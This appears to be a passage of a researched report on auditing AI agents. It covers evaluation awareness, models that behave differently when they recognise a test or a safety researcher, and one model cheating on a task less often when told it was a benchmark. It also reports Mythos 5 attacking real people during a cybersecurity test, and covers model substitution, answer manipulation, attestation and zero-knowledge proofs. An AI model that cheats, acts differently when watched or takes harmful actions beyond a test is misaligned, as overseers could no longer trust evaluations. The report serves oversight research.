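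These results are encouraging, but other researchers had already found both natural behaviours, so the method confirmed known faults rather than discovering new ones. Kane and colleagues don't establish how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there, and they didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also needs examples of the unwanted behaviour, so somebody must first think of that behaviour. It doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, so an auditor could tell the insurer that its model probably invents policy terms in some situation, but not which one. The insurer would also have to ask the model's developer to run the test, unless the developer lets customers train the model this way.

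### When the target recognises the test

An audit is useful only if the target behaves much the same in the test as it would with customers. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could therefore undermine every result so far.

Petri's conversations used to contain many clues that they were tests. *Petri 2.0* separates clues that come from the task itself from those that come from careless staging. A scenario about a model with access to company secrets has to include that access, which is unusual however the scenario is written. But the auditor can fix mistakes such as a customer who speaks unnaturally or a database that contradicts itself.

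Anthropic tried two ways to reduce evaluation awareness. An AI classifier checked each message from the auditor model and sent it back for a rewrite if it seemed unrealistic. Researchers also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding names, places and background so that the auditor model had less to invent. On Claude models, the new seeds alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These reductions are relative, so if a model had mentioned being tested in 40% of transcripts, a 47.3% reduction would bring that to about 21%.

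The figures count only cases in which the model stated its suspicion. Anthropic expected more realistic tests to reduce unspoken awareness too, but had no firm evidence of how much. The classifier is off by default in the current version of Petri, so readers can't tell whether it was on from a report that an auditor "used Petri".

Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative in the tests that the remedies had made more realistic. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had never noticed the honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave that many of the scenarios contain. The rewriting had moved it later in the conversation and surrounded it with routine material. A low score can therefore mean either that the target resisted the temptation or that it didn't see one, and the only way to tell is to read the transcript.

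Recent models recognise tests more often. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI report from December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

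Anthropic's figure for the same model is much lower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's published assessment, in which 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts reached the threshold for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. Both figures can be right because the two organizations counted different things. UK AISI used a looser criterion, counting runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic looked inside the model and counted transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to affect a choice. Anthropic's smaller figure is more worrying for an auditor. cheema criticizes the company for not saying in which direction the choices changed, or by how much.

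### How much awareness changes behaviour

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested, as people do.

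The researchers' explanation is that a model's behaviour depends on the purpose it infers for the test. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its performance. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its performance substantially, and a false purpose moved it in the opposite direction from the true one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would stop at in ordinary work, which would give the insurer a false alarm.

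A small experiment suggests that false passes also happen. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an easy way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. With an added sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. An auditor who saw only the second result would underestimate the cheating almost fivefold. The added sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

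peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. It may also fit better with Hsu and Arnesen's results than it first appears to. The added sentence mentions behaviour, so it tells the model something about the purpose of the test as well as that there is one. Together the two studies make it hard to correct for evaluation awareness with a simple adjustment, because the auditor wouldn't know whether to adjust the result up or down.

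In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave unsound reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence of a fault, whether or not the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

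An insurer can learn more from an audit its claims agent fails than from one it passes. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment in a test, the insurer should investigate, because the agent could make the same mistake with a real customer. But if the agent refuses and its reasoning mentions a test, the insurer has learned little about how it would handle a real claim.

### Who the target thinks it is talking to

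A target may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published a study of this called *user awareness in frontier models*. Some AI tools place the user's email address where the model can read it, so the researchers varied the user's name, email address and employer while keeping the tasks the same. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans.

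The average differences were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had just said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. They graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale and refused borderline requests about as often as for anyone else. For a few individuals, mostly safety researchers, the differences were several times larger. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported lower confidence in their own behaviour with one of these people than with ordinary users.

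None of these tasks resembles an insurance claim, and a difference of a point or two in stated confidence does not measure how often a system fails. The study is more relevant to how auditors usually work. Many tests use invented names and companies, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on a real identity. If an auditor logs in with a work address from a well-known safety organisation, the target may respond to that identity and behave differently than it would with a customer.

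Reading the model's reasoning would have revealed little of this. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of 14,066 trials and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. Some older models mentioned the user in up to 64% of cases. In most newer models, these mentions have nearly disappeared, but the differences in behaviour remain. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash is the main exception. This limits what *Petri 2.0*'s 47.3% can show, because a method that counts stated suspicion will show progress if models stop mentioning it.

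In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by random samples of real conversations, because they don't let an auditor anticipate new problems. The insurer has reason to want both real conversations and tests by an auditing agent. Last week's conversations were not staged, but any wrong answers in them have already reached customers. An auditing agent can question the next version of the claims agent before any customer does.

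## Continuous assurance from live systems

An audit report from March soon describes versions of the insurer's agents that are no longer in use. Continuous assurance replaces the report with a result that software keeps recalculating from operating data, such as conversation logs, test results and settings.

The model comes from cybersecurity, where a company's posture is the current state of its controls, recalculated as new data arrive. A posture tool might check every hour what share of employees' laptops are encrypted. Lupo and colleagues propose doing the same for AI with their Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP) framework. They also borrow from financial control the idea that a safeguard must suit the risk, work in practice and be affordable to maintain.

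They give no figures on whether posture management made companies more secure. The comparison is also limited, because software can look up whether a laptop is encrypted, but deciding whether an agent explained a flood exclusion correctly takes judgement, and a judge model can get it wrong.

### From one claim to a company-wide result

TAIP starts with a claim that managers are willing to stand behind. The auditor breaks it down into objectives and risks, then connects each risk to tests that record a success or a failure with the time. For one risk at the insurer, this might look as follows:

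| Step | At the insurer |
|---|---|
| Claim | The claims agent describes customers' cover correctly |
| Risk | The agent relies on last year's policies |
| Control | The agent may use only the current policy database |
| Evidence source | A program compares the agent's policy files with the current ones every hour |
| Threshold | The files match in at least 99% of checks |
| Result | 715 matches in 720 checks over a month (99.3%), a pass |

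The claim has other risks, such as the agent misreading an up-to-date policy. The auditor gives each risk a weight. The software then calculates the weighted average of the scores, compares it with the next threshold, and repeats this at each level up to the claim. Managers see the result as green, amber or red.

Several claims about one agent can be combined into a profile of that agent, and the profiles of all 200 agents into a profile of the insurer. In the last step, which Lupo and colleagues call the ecosystem level, companies would share their results with regulators and industry bodies. This step is still a plan, because TAIP has no standard format for exchanging results. Each company also sets its own weights and thresholds, so a green result from one insurer would not mean the same as one from another.

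TAIP's most useful idea is to separate the requirements a company must meet from the tests it runs. Traditional audits often combine the two, so a new rule means a new audit. In TAIP, the rules are settings applied to the test results. Suppose a scan finds personal data in 0.3% of the insurer's conversations. The insurer's own policy allows 0.5%, but its contract with a hospital allows only 0.1%. A single scan is enough to show that the insurer meets its own policy but violates the contract.

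This would save a lot of work at a company with 5,200 new versions a year and 40 criteria. It would save less when a new rule covers something no existing test measures, such as whether customers understand the agent's answers. Someone then has to design a test, which is usually the hard part.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

Lupo and colleagues work through one full case. FairOrg, an invented Australian professional services firm with 2,000 staff, gives a pilot group Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. It also releases an agent of its own called PolicyHelper. The board takes a voluntary Australian guideline on protecting AI systems and managing data, and turns it into a claim that both systems protect data and resist attack throughout their lives. Seven tests supply the evidence:

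| Part of the claim | What the test checks | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Files have a sensitivity label | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Data protection | Rules stop Copilot from summarising files labelled as sensitive | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Data protection | The log records every interaction | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Data protection | Controls keep company data out of unapproved AI tools | 0.10 | 0.90 |
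| Resistance to attack | Simulated attacks before release fail | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Resistance to attack | A filter against abusive prompts is active | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Resistance to attack | Users need multifactor login and an approved device | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Data protection makes up 60% of the total and resistance to attack 40%. The calculation is:

data protection = 0.35 × 0.78 + 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.85

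resistance to attack = 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.77

whole claim = 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.818

The threshold is 80% at each step. Data protection passes, resistance to attack fails, and the overall claim passes with 81.8%. FairOrg's managers see "Green with Exceptions" and have to fix PolicyHelper's vulnerability to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads.

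Because the firm and its scores are invented, the case shows that someone can carry out the calculation, but not that the result would be right. The result is also fragile. The score of 0.70 comes from ten simulated attacks, three of which succeeded. If one more had succeeded, the claim would have scored 79.8% and missed the threshold. Ten attacks are too few to support such a fine distinction, since the exact 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate is about 7% to 65%.

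The rule for passing results up the tree matters even more. In the worked example, each part passes up its score, so a part that narrowly fails still contributes 0.77. Elsewhere, Lupo and colleagues write that each part's success or failure becomes the input to the part above. Under that rule, data protection would count as 1 and resistance to attack as 0, so the claim would score 60%, a clear fail from the same seven tests.

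Averaging can also hide how controls depend on each other. The rules that stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files work only on labelled files. If 78% of sensitive files have a label and the rules block 85% of those, only about 66% of sensitive files are protected, even though the data protection score is 85%.

### How thirteen audit frameworks scored

Before designing TAIP, Lupo and colleagues looked for an existing framework they could use instead. Their search returned 20,973 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they read 124 papers in full and kept 13 frameworks. Most of the papers they rejected at this last stage were about using AI to carry out audits rather than auditing AI.

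They scored each framework in three areas. Governance covers how claims become risks and thresholds, operations covers the form in which evidence arrives, and audit covers how evidence leads to a conclusion. The scale runs from 0 to 5:

- 0: no defined process
- 1: documents and checklists
- 2: defined risks and controls, with mostly manual evidence
- 3: evidence in a form that software can read
- 4: continuous evidence and automatic checking
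- 5: results that organisations can share, and audits by AI agents

The frameworks fell into three groups. The first describes the steps of an audit in detail but relies on documents. It includes CapAI, a procedure for assessing systems under the EU's AI Act, which scored 3 for governance and 2 for both audit and operations. The second group, which includes ALTAI and the NIST framework, sets out principles and risks but no audit method, and both of these scored 0 for audit. The third group collects technical records continuously without defining what is acceptable. It includes Hybrid-DLT, a blockchain-based framework that scored 4 for operations and 0 for governance and audit. Lupo and colleagues consider level 4 in all three areas the minimum for continuous assurance, and no framework reached it.

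They then scored TAIP on the same scale and gave it 4 in every area. They acknowledge that a scale they designed may favour their own framework. The scoring rules add to this concern, because a framework can't score above 2 for audit if its governance or operations score is low. The low audit scores therefore partly reflect the rules. SMACTR scored only 2 for audit, although its auditors test the system.

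The narrower finding that these frameworks depend on evidence people collect by hand is convincing, and anyone can check it by reading ALTAI. But the gap may already be smaller than the comparison suggests. In January 2026, ETSI, a European standards body, published *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*, which is not among the thirteen frameworks compared. It specifies machine-readable criteria, automatic collection of evidence and a conformity status that changes with the results. The AI Act does not require this method, as ETSI points out.

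### What a green result can hide

One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets. Software scans its outputs and logs for personal data, and the assistant passes if at most 0.5% of them contain any. In the example month the figure is 0.3%, so the assistant is "conformant". At that rate, 3,000 of the insurer's conversations would contain a leak each day. Each leak counts as one failure, whether it reveals a customer's first name or a cancer diagnosis.

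ETSI's example sets the limit above zero partly because scanners raise false alarms. This is reasonable, but the 0.3% could be mostly scanner errors or mostly real leaks, and the status would be the same in both cases.

Weighted averages make severity harder still to see. Suppose the claims agent has three risks, with a threshold of 95% for the whole:

| Risk | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about cover | 0.5 | 99% |
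| Leaks of personal data | 0.3 | 99% |
| Unauthorised payments | 0.2 | 80% |

The agent passes with a score of 95.2%, although one in five attempts to get an unauthorised payment from it succeeds. If the agent did fail, few people outside its team might notice, because the insurer's overall score would still be 99.5% with 199 of 200 agents passing.

Lupo and colleagues compare the roll-up to a supermarket bill, which reduces many different items to one total. This works for a bill because every item is priced in the same currency. A missing label and a stolen payment have no common unit, so someone has to choose how to weight them, and that person usually works for the auditee.

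TAIP records every failed part as an exception, even when the total is green. Engineers who see the exceptions can act on them, but a regulator or customer who receives only the color can't. A better rule for the insurer would turn the whole result red after certain failures, such as unauthorised payments, regardless of the average.

Missing logs can be worse than bad scores because nothing looks wrong. Suppose the claims agent has 5,000 conversations in a day, but the log contains only 4,900. Reviewers find four wrong answers in the log, a rate of 0.08%, so the agent appears to meet its limit of 1 in 1,000. The other 100 conversations are missing because the agent crashed partway through, and ten of them contained a wrong answer. The true rate is 0.28%, almost three times the limit. The insurer could detect this by comparing the log with a separate count of conversations, and could treat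 every missing conversation as a failure until someone explains it. TAIP doesn't protect against this problem, since Lupo and colleagues leave the integrity of the evidence to other controls.

A badly chosen threshold has the same effect. Lupo and colleagues illustrate how managers set a threshold with one that requires controls to prevent invented answers in 98% of cases. At the insurer, this would allow 20,000 bad conversations a day while the dashboard stayed green, even if the evidence behind it were accurate.

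The threshold problem can occur even without bad data. In their smallest example, a claim has only one risk, that nobody notices a model's performance getting worse. The daily check succeeds on 90% of days. The risk's threshold is 95%, so the risk fails, but the claim's threshold is only 90%, so the claim turns green.

### Reviewing real conversations

Live data greatly improve coverage. A judge model that reads every conversation covers every version of the insurer's agents, compared with about 15% of versions under AIUC-1's quarterly retesting. It also reads real customers' questions, which matters because benchmarks give only a narrow view of how a system behaves once it interacts with outside data and other automated systems, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues.

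People still have to review what the judge flags. The judge in the earlier example catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. If the insurer's agents fail in 0.1% of their million daily conversations, the judge flags about 10,800 conversations a day, of which 800 are real failures. At two minutes each, checking the flags would take about 45 people working eight hours a day, far fewer than the 4,000 needed to read everything but still a large department. Skipping the check is risky too. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors verify automatic alerts before treating them as evidence that a system has got worse.

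Reviewing the claims agent's conversations one at a time would still miss the cancellation agent's false reports. The insurer could catch them by automatically comparing each reported cancellation with what the customer asked for. The check needs records from both agents and a way to match them.

Collecting such records is technically feasible. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes several systems that run monitoring separately so that it doesn't slow down their answers. Developers of systems that warn about struggling students use such records to watch for demographic bias and changes in the incoming data. However, a company can monitor a great deal and still miss the faults that matter.

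Ordinary logs are also weak evidence. Engineers write them to find bugs, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that they are not guaranteed to be complete or to show whether someone has altered them. It proposes audit records that have a fixed structure, cover every relevant action by design and reveal tampering. For the claims agent, a useful record would include the customer's question, the answer, the model version, the agent's instructions at the time and any payment it made.

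A more complete record poses a greater risk to privacy. Insurance conversations contain diagnoses, addresses and bank details, and a scanner has to read this personal data to detect leaks. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits auditors' access to some datasets. ETSI's method reduces the exposure by having software turn the raw data into measurements before sending them to the auditor. The auditor then sees a figure such as 0.3% rather than customers' medical histories, but cannot directly check the figure. The insurer could let the auditor inspect a small random sample on its premises, with names removed where possible.

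Deleting records early protects customers from leaks but can also leave them without evidence in a dispute. In ETSI's support-ticket example, the company keeps its evidence for 180 days. If a customer disputes a rejected claim after seven months, nobody may be able to reconstruct what the agent said.

### Findings that expire

An audit can become outdated even if the company changes nothing, because most companies rent their models from a developer. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested how long audit findings last. Facchini asked models from five developers whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. The test ran in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

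Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. It gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than others on average in 2025, and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names in 2025 had disappeared by 2026. The overall pattern of nine effects differed significantly between the two years, although no single effect passed the strictest test. Five weeks later, the university gap was almost unchanged. The records from 2025 don't show which model answered, so the cause of the changes between years is uncertain.

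Replacing a model had larger effects. The university gap in the share of founders who received funding was 7 percentage points with DeepSeek's older model and 33 with its successor. Among founders who received funding, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who repeated last year's test and looked only at amounts would have reported a big improvement.

One finding that did last was that every model favoured elite universities in every round of the main test. A general warning based on an audit of many models can therefore hold for longer than a precise number from an audit of one. Facchini developed most of the theory after seeing the first two rounds and ran few repeats, so the study is better evidence that findings can go out of date than of how fast they do.

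Customers may get little warning before a model is retired or replaced. Facchini found that developers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where stated and actual notice could be compared, the developer had promised six months and gave three. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to a newer one, and announced the change in its changelog but not in the model's responses.

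An audit finding should therefore list the conditions under which it holds. Brundage and colleagues suggest naming the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system, and downgrading the finding automatically when any of these changes materially. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws a similar lesson from aviation, where engineers may have to requalify a software tool after it changes. It recommends that every governance document state which events invalidate it, when it expires even if none of them occurs, and who must start the review. It finds that no current AI governance instrument does all this, although the AI Act comes close because its certificates expire and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

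Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews, and software would monitor settings and behaviour continuously. It is hard to decide which changes are big enough to trigger a review. Financial auditors have established thresholds for what is material, but AI auditors have not agreed on any.

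The insurer could sort updates by what they might break instead of auditing each one in full. A new greeting might require only a rerun of the standard questions, while new policy terms might require a fresh sample of answers about cover. Giving the agent permission to make payments would suspend the old finding until an auditor had tested the agent again. Someone outside the team releasing the update should do the sorting, because that team has a reason to call every change small.

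The insurer also needs a way to decide when to reopen an audit because of changes that nobody announces. Between September and October 2026, the university gap in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 grew noticeably, while the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini can't tell whether the model had changed or the result was noise. In either case, a rule that reopened the audit only when the name changed would have missed the increase. The insurer could ask each agent the same few hundred questions every night and reopen the audit if the answers shift clearly for several nights in a row.

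## Proving that the tested system is the deployed one

Like Facchini, auditors cannot rely on a model's name to determine whether the model has changed. If the insurer's claims agent passes 3,000 tests on Monday, the result applies to customers on Tuesday only if the agent still uses the same model and instructions. A version number doesn't prove this, because the auditee assigns it.

Companies have commercial reasons to switch models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money unnoticed, such as using a smaller model when demand is high, storing the model's weights less precisely, cutting the reasoning short or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Intermediaries can also switch models, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to reduce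 costs. An honest insurer could therefore make a false statement about its agent if a supplier deceived it.

Cheating is easier in an automated audit than in an on-site one. An auditor on the premises can at least watch an engineer start the test on the production server, but visiting the insurer for each of its 5,200 versions a year is impractical. An automated audit sends thousands of requests over the internet, often from one account, and the audited company can direct that account to a better model with a few lines of software.

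### Altered answers

The audited company can also keep the same model but change the answers the auditor receives. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) points out that a company usually controls both the system and the interface through which the auditor tests it. If the auditor has no other source of information, they can't detect a manipulation that makes the answers pass the audit.

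An auditee may need to change only a few of its system's answers to pass an audit. Suppose a hiring tool advances 120 of 400 men (30%) and 60 of 300 women (20%), an impact ratio of 0.67. Changing the answers for 12 women raises the ratio to 0.80 and leaves the other 688 answers as they were. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditee's best strategy is to meet the criterion while changing as few answers as possible. The auditor can privately work out what answers to expect and look for results that don't fit. This would expose crude manipulation, but changed answers for 12 borderline applicants out of 700 would be hard to spot.

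A second source of data is more useful here. If the auditor learns the real decisions for 50 of the 300 women, there is an 89% chance that those 50 include at least one of the 12. Applicants sometimes misremember, so a single mismatch would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove cheating.

### Detecting a substitute from outside

Customers can sometimes detect a different model from its answers alone. Model equality testing compares a sample of answers from the provider with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, reports that the test detected various alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%, using about ten answers per prompt. Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy, so they can only compare today's answers with earlier ones.

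Partial substitution is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several detection methods against providers that substitute the model at random. Song reports from their work that model equality testing fails when the provider substitutes 20% of answers or fewer. A newer method, described in *API-TAIL* (2026), does better. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When that release supplied 10% of the answers, the method detected it 33% of the time on one set of prompts and 69% on another, using 200 requests. With 400 requests, the rates were 62% and 93%. But on long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%. A previous release is also the substitute the insurer is most likely to receive by mistake, for example if one server misses an update.

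### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation replaces this guesswork with a signed statement from a secure chip about which code and model it ran. It relies on fingerprints, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file at all. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a full audit around it:

1. The chip starts a public program inside an enclave, a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and signs a fingerprint of the program.
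2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. Neither sees the other's files.
3. The program runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that links the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, and the program publishes it in a public log.
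5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave loads it only if its fingerprint matches the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the question, the model and the test result.

The fifth step shows whether the system a customer uses on Tuesday is the same one that was tested on Monday. It would also have answered Facchini's question, because a changed model has a different fingerprint even if its name stays the same.

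The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is relative to the same kind of processor without an enclave.) Most of the overhead arose because the enclave had no GPU. The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the full model. Their design can prove that one model is a compressed version of the other, but a developer who serves the full model is still serving a model the auditor didn't test.

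Newer hardware has removed much of this overhead. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 GPU in which secure mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. Schnabl and colleagues could not yet spread a model over several secure GPUs, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Commercial services also exist. Microsoft's service publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

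The insurer needs the signed statement to cover the claims agent's system prompt, tools and permissions as well as the model. A fingerprint of the model alone would stay the same if someone rewrote the prompt.

Everyone involved must trust the chip's manufacturer. Song objects that this moves trust to the manufacturer's keys and software, and that the method doesn't extend to some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs. Researchers have also broken enclaves, sometimes with cheap physical attacks, and the auditee often keeps the machine in its own building. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on chips from several manufacturers so that customers can choose which to trust, but compromising one chip would then be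 enough to leak the model or the questions.

Imamura (2026) warns in *Attestable Audit* that a developer can also cheat without breaking anything, by running many audits and showing only the good ones. An agent that fails in 0.1% of conversations has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests in an audit. If the developer repeats the audit 20 times with fresh questions, the chance of at least one clean result is 64%, and the chip will correctly sign that result. Imamura recommends that customers specify in advance which audit they require. They should also insist on a public log of every run, including those the developer abandoned.

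### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits the developer to that model. Software translates the model into a long list of equations, each linking one step of the calculation to the next. For every test answer, the developer produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy all the equations. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The check uses random challenges that the developer cannot choose, so a false calculation has almost no chance of passing.

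*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to whole evaluations. The developer runs the test normally, then proves that each answer came from the model and bundles the proofs with the score. Later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that it came from the same model. The method worked, but proofs for a toy language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds per token. At that rate, proving a 200-token answer would take more than six days unless many machines shared the work.

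In ZKAudit, from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer also commits to the training data and proves that training on these data produced the model. An auditor can then ask for the result of a calculation on the data and weights without seeing either. However, ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't detect training data manipulated before the commitment.

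The systems have improved enormously since then:

| System | Model | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

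The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster method that opens only one path through the model's internal values. Committing to all the values takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the method gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof because it checks only a sample of the calculation.

According to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*, Anthropic's system, FlashProve, processes windows of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only the last step, whether the model's most likely next token is the one claimed. This takes about nine seconds of GPU time per token checked. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. FlashProve also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the same text.

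Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the complete reply, including where it ends and any random choices made in generating it. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing it and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Because Sable's proofs reveal some of the model's internal values, Solberg recommends it for open models only. About 20,000 proofs, or fewer than seven audits of 3,000 tests each, would leak a closed model's weights.

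If the insurer's tests are about that long, proving 3,000 of them at Sable's price would cost $192 per version, or about $1 million a year for all 5,200 versions. Proving every customer conversation would cost $64,000 a day, while proving 3,000 randomly chosen answers would cost another $192 a day. If the provider has to commit to the day's answers before learning which ones it must prove, 3,000 valid proofs show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the answers came from a system other than the tested one. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full proofs for occasional audits and sampling for high-volume use, but considers secure hardware the better choice where people are willing to trust it.

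A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve and Sable prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers normally use rounded decimals. In Sable, the two versions of Qwen2.5 disagree on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. In FlashProve, the two versions disagree at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If a provider proves the whole-number version but serves the usual one, the proved model is still not the deployed one. The provider could instead serve the whole-number version, as Sable intends, and accept some loss of accuracy.

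Song's FlashProve-Next instead checks random parts of the normal calculation and allows for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Even with the default settings, proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 100 times as long as producing it. Song expects providers to prove about 1% of replies.

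Song also describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a developer commits to a nominally large model whose weights, many of them zero, make most of the calculation trivial. The proofs are valid because the answers do come from the committed weights. The attack undermines claims about the model's size, but it is less of a threat to an audit of behaviour because the hollow model itself would have to pass the tests.

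### Secret and varied tests

An auditee that knows the questions in advance can prepare for them and still give a valid proof of its results. It might train the model on the test or, without attestation, switch to another model that gives the same answers to those questions. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies the second case. An auditor who repeats the same questions will find nothing wrong, even if the replacement behaves differently on all others. The nightly test of a few hundred fixed questions has this weakness. The provider could even defeat it by accident if it stores and reuses answers to frequent questions.

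Secret questions prevent preparation only until the auditor uses them, because a provider can read and keep whatever arrives through its ordinary interface. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave hides the questions from the developer, who learns only the overall score. But customers don't see the questions either, so someone they trust has to confirm that the test is difficult and relevant. In this design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test.

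Auditors can also write fresh questions for every visit, which auditing agents make easy. Comparisons between two versions are more precise when the questions are identical, so the insurer could keep half of the test fixed and renew the other half. If the tested agent did much better on the old half, the auditor would suspect that someone had prepared it for those questions. None of this helps if the model recognises tests in general and behaves differently in them, and checking its fingerprint wouldn't reveal this because the fingerprint is the same in both situations.

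### When the proof is valid but the test is poor

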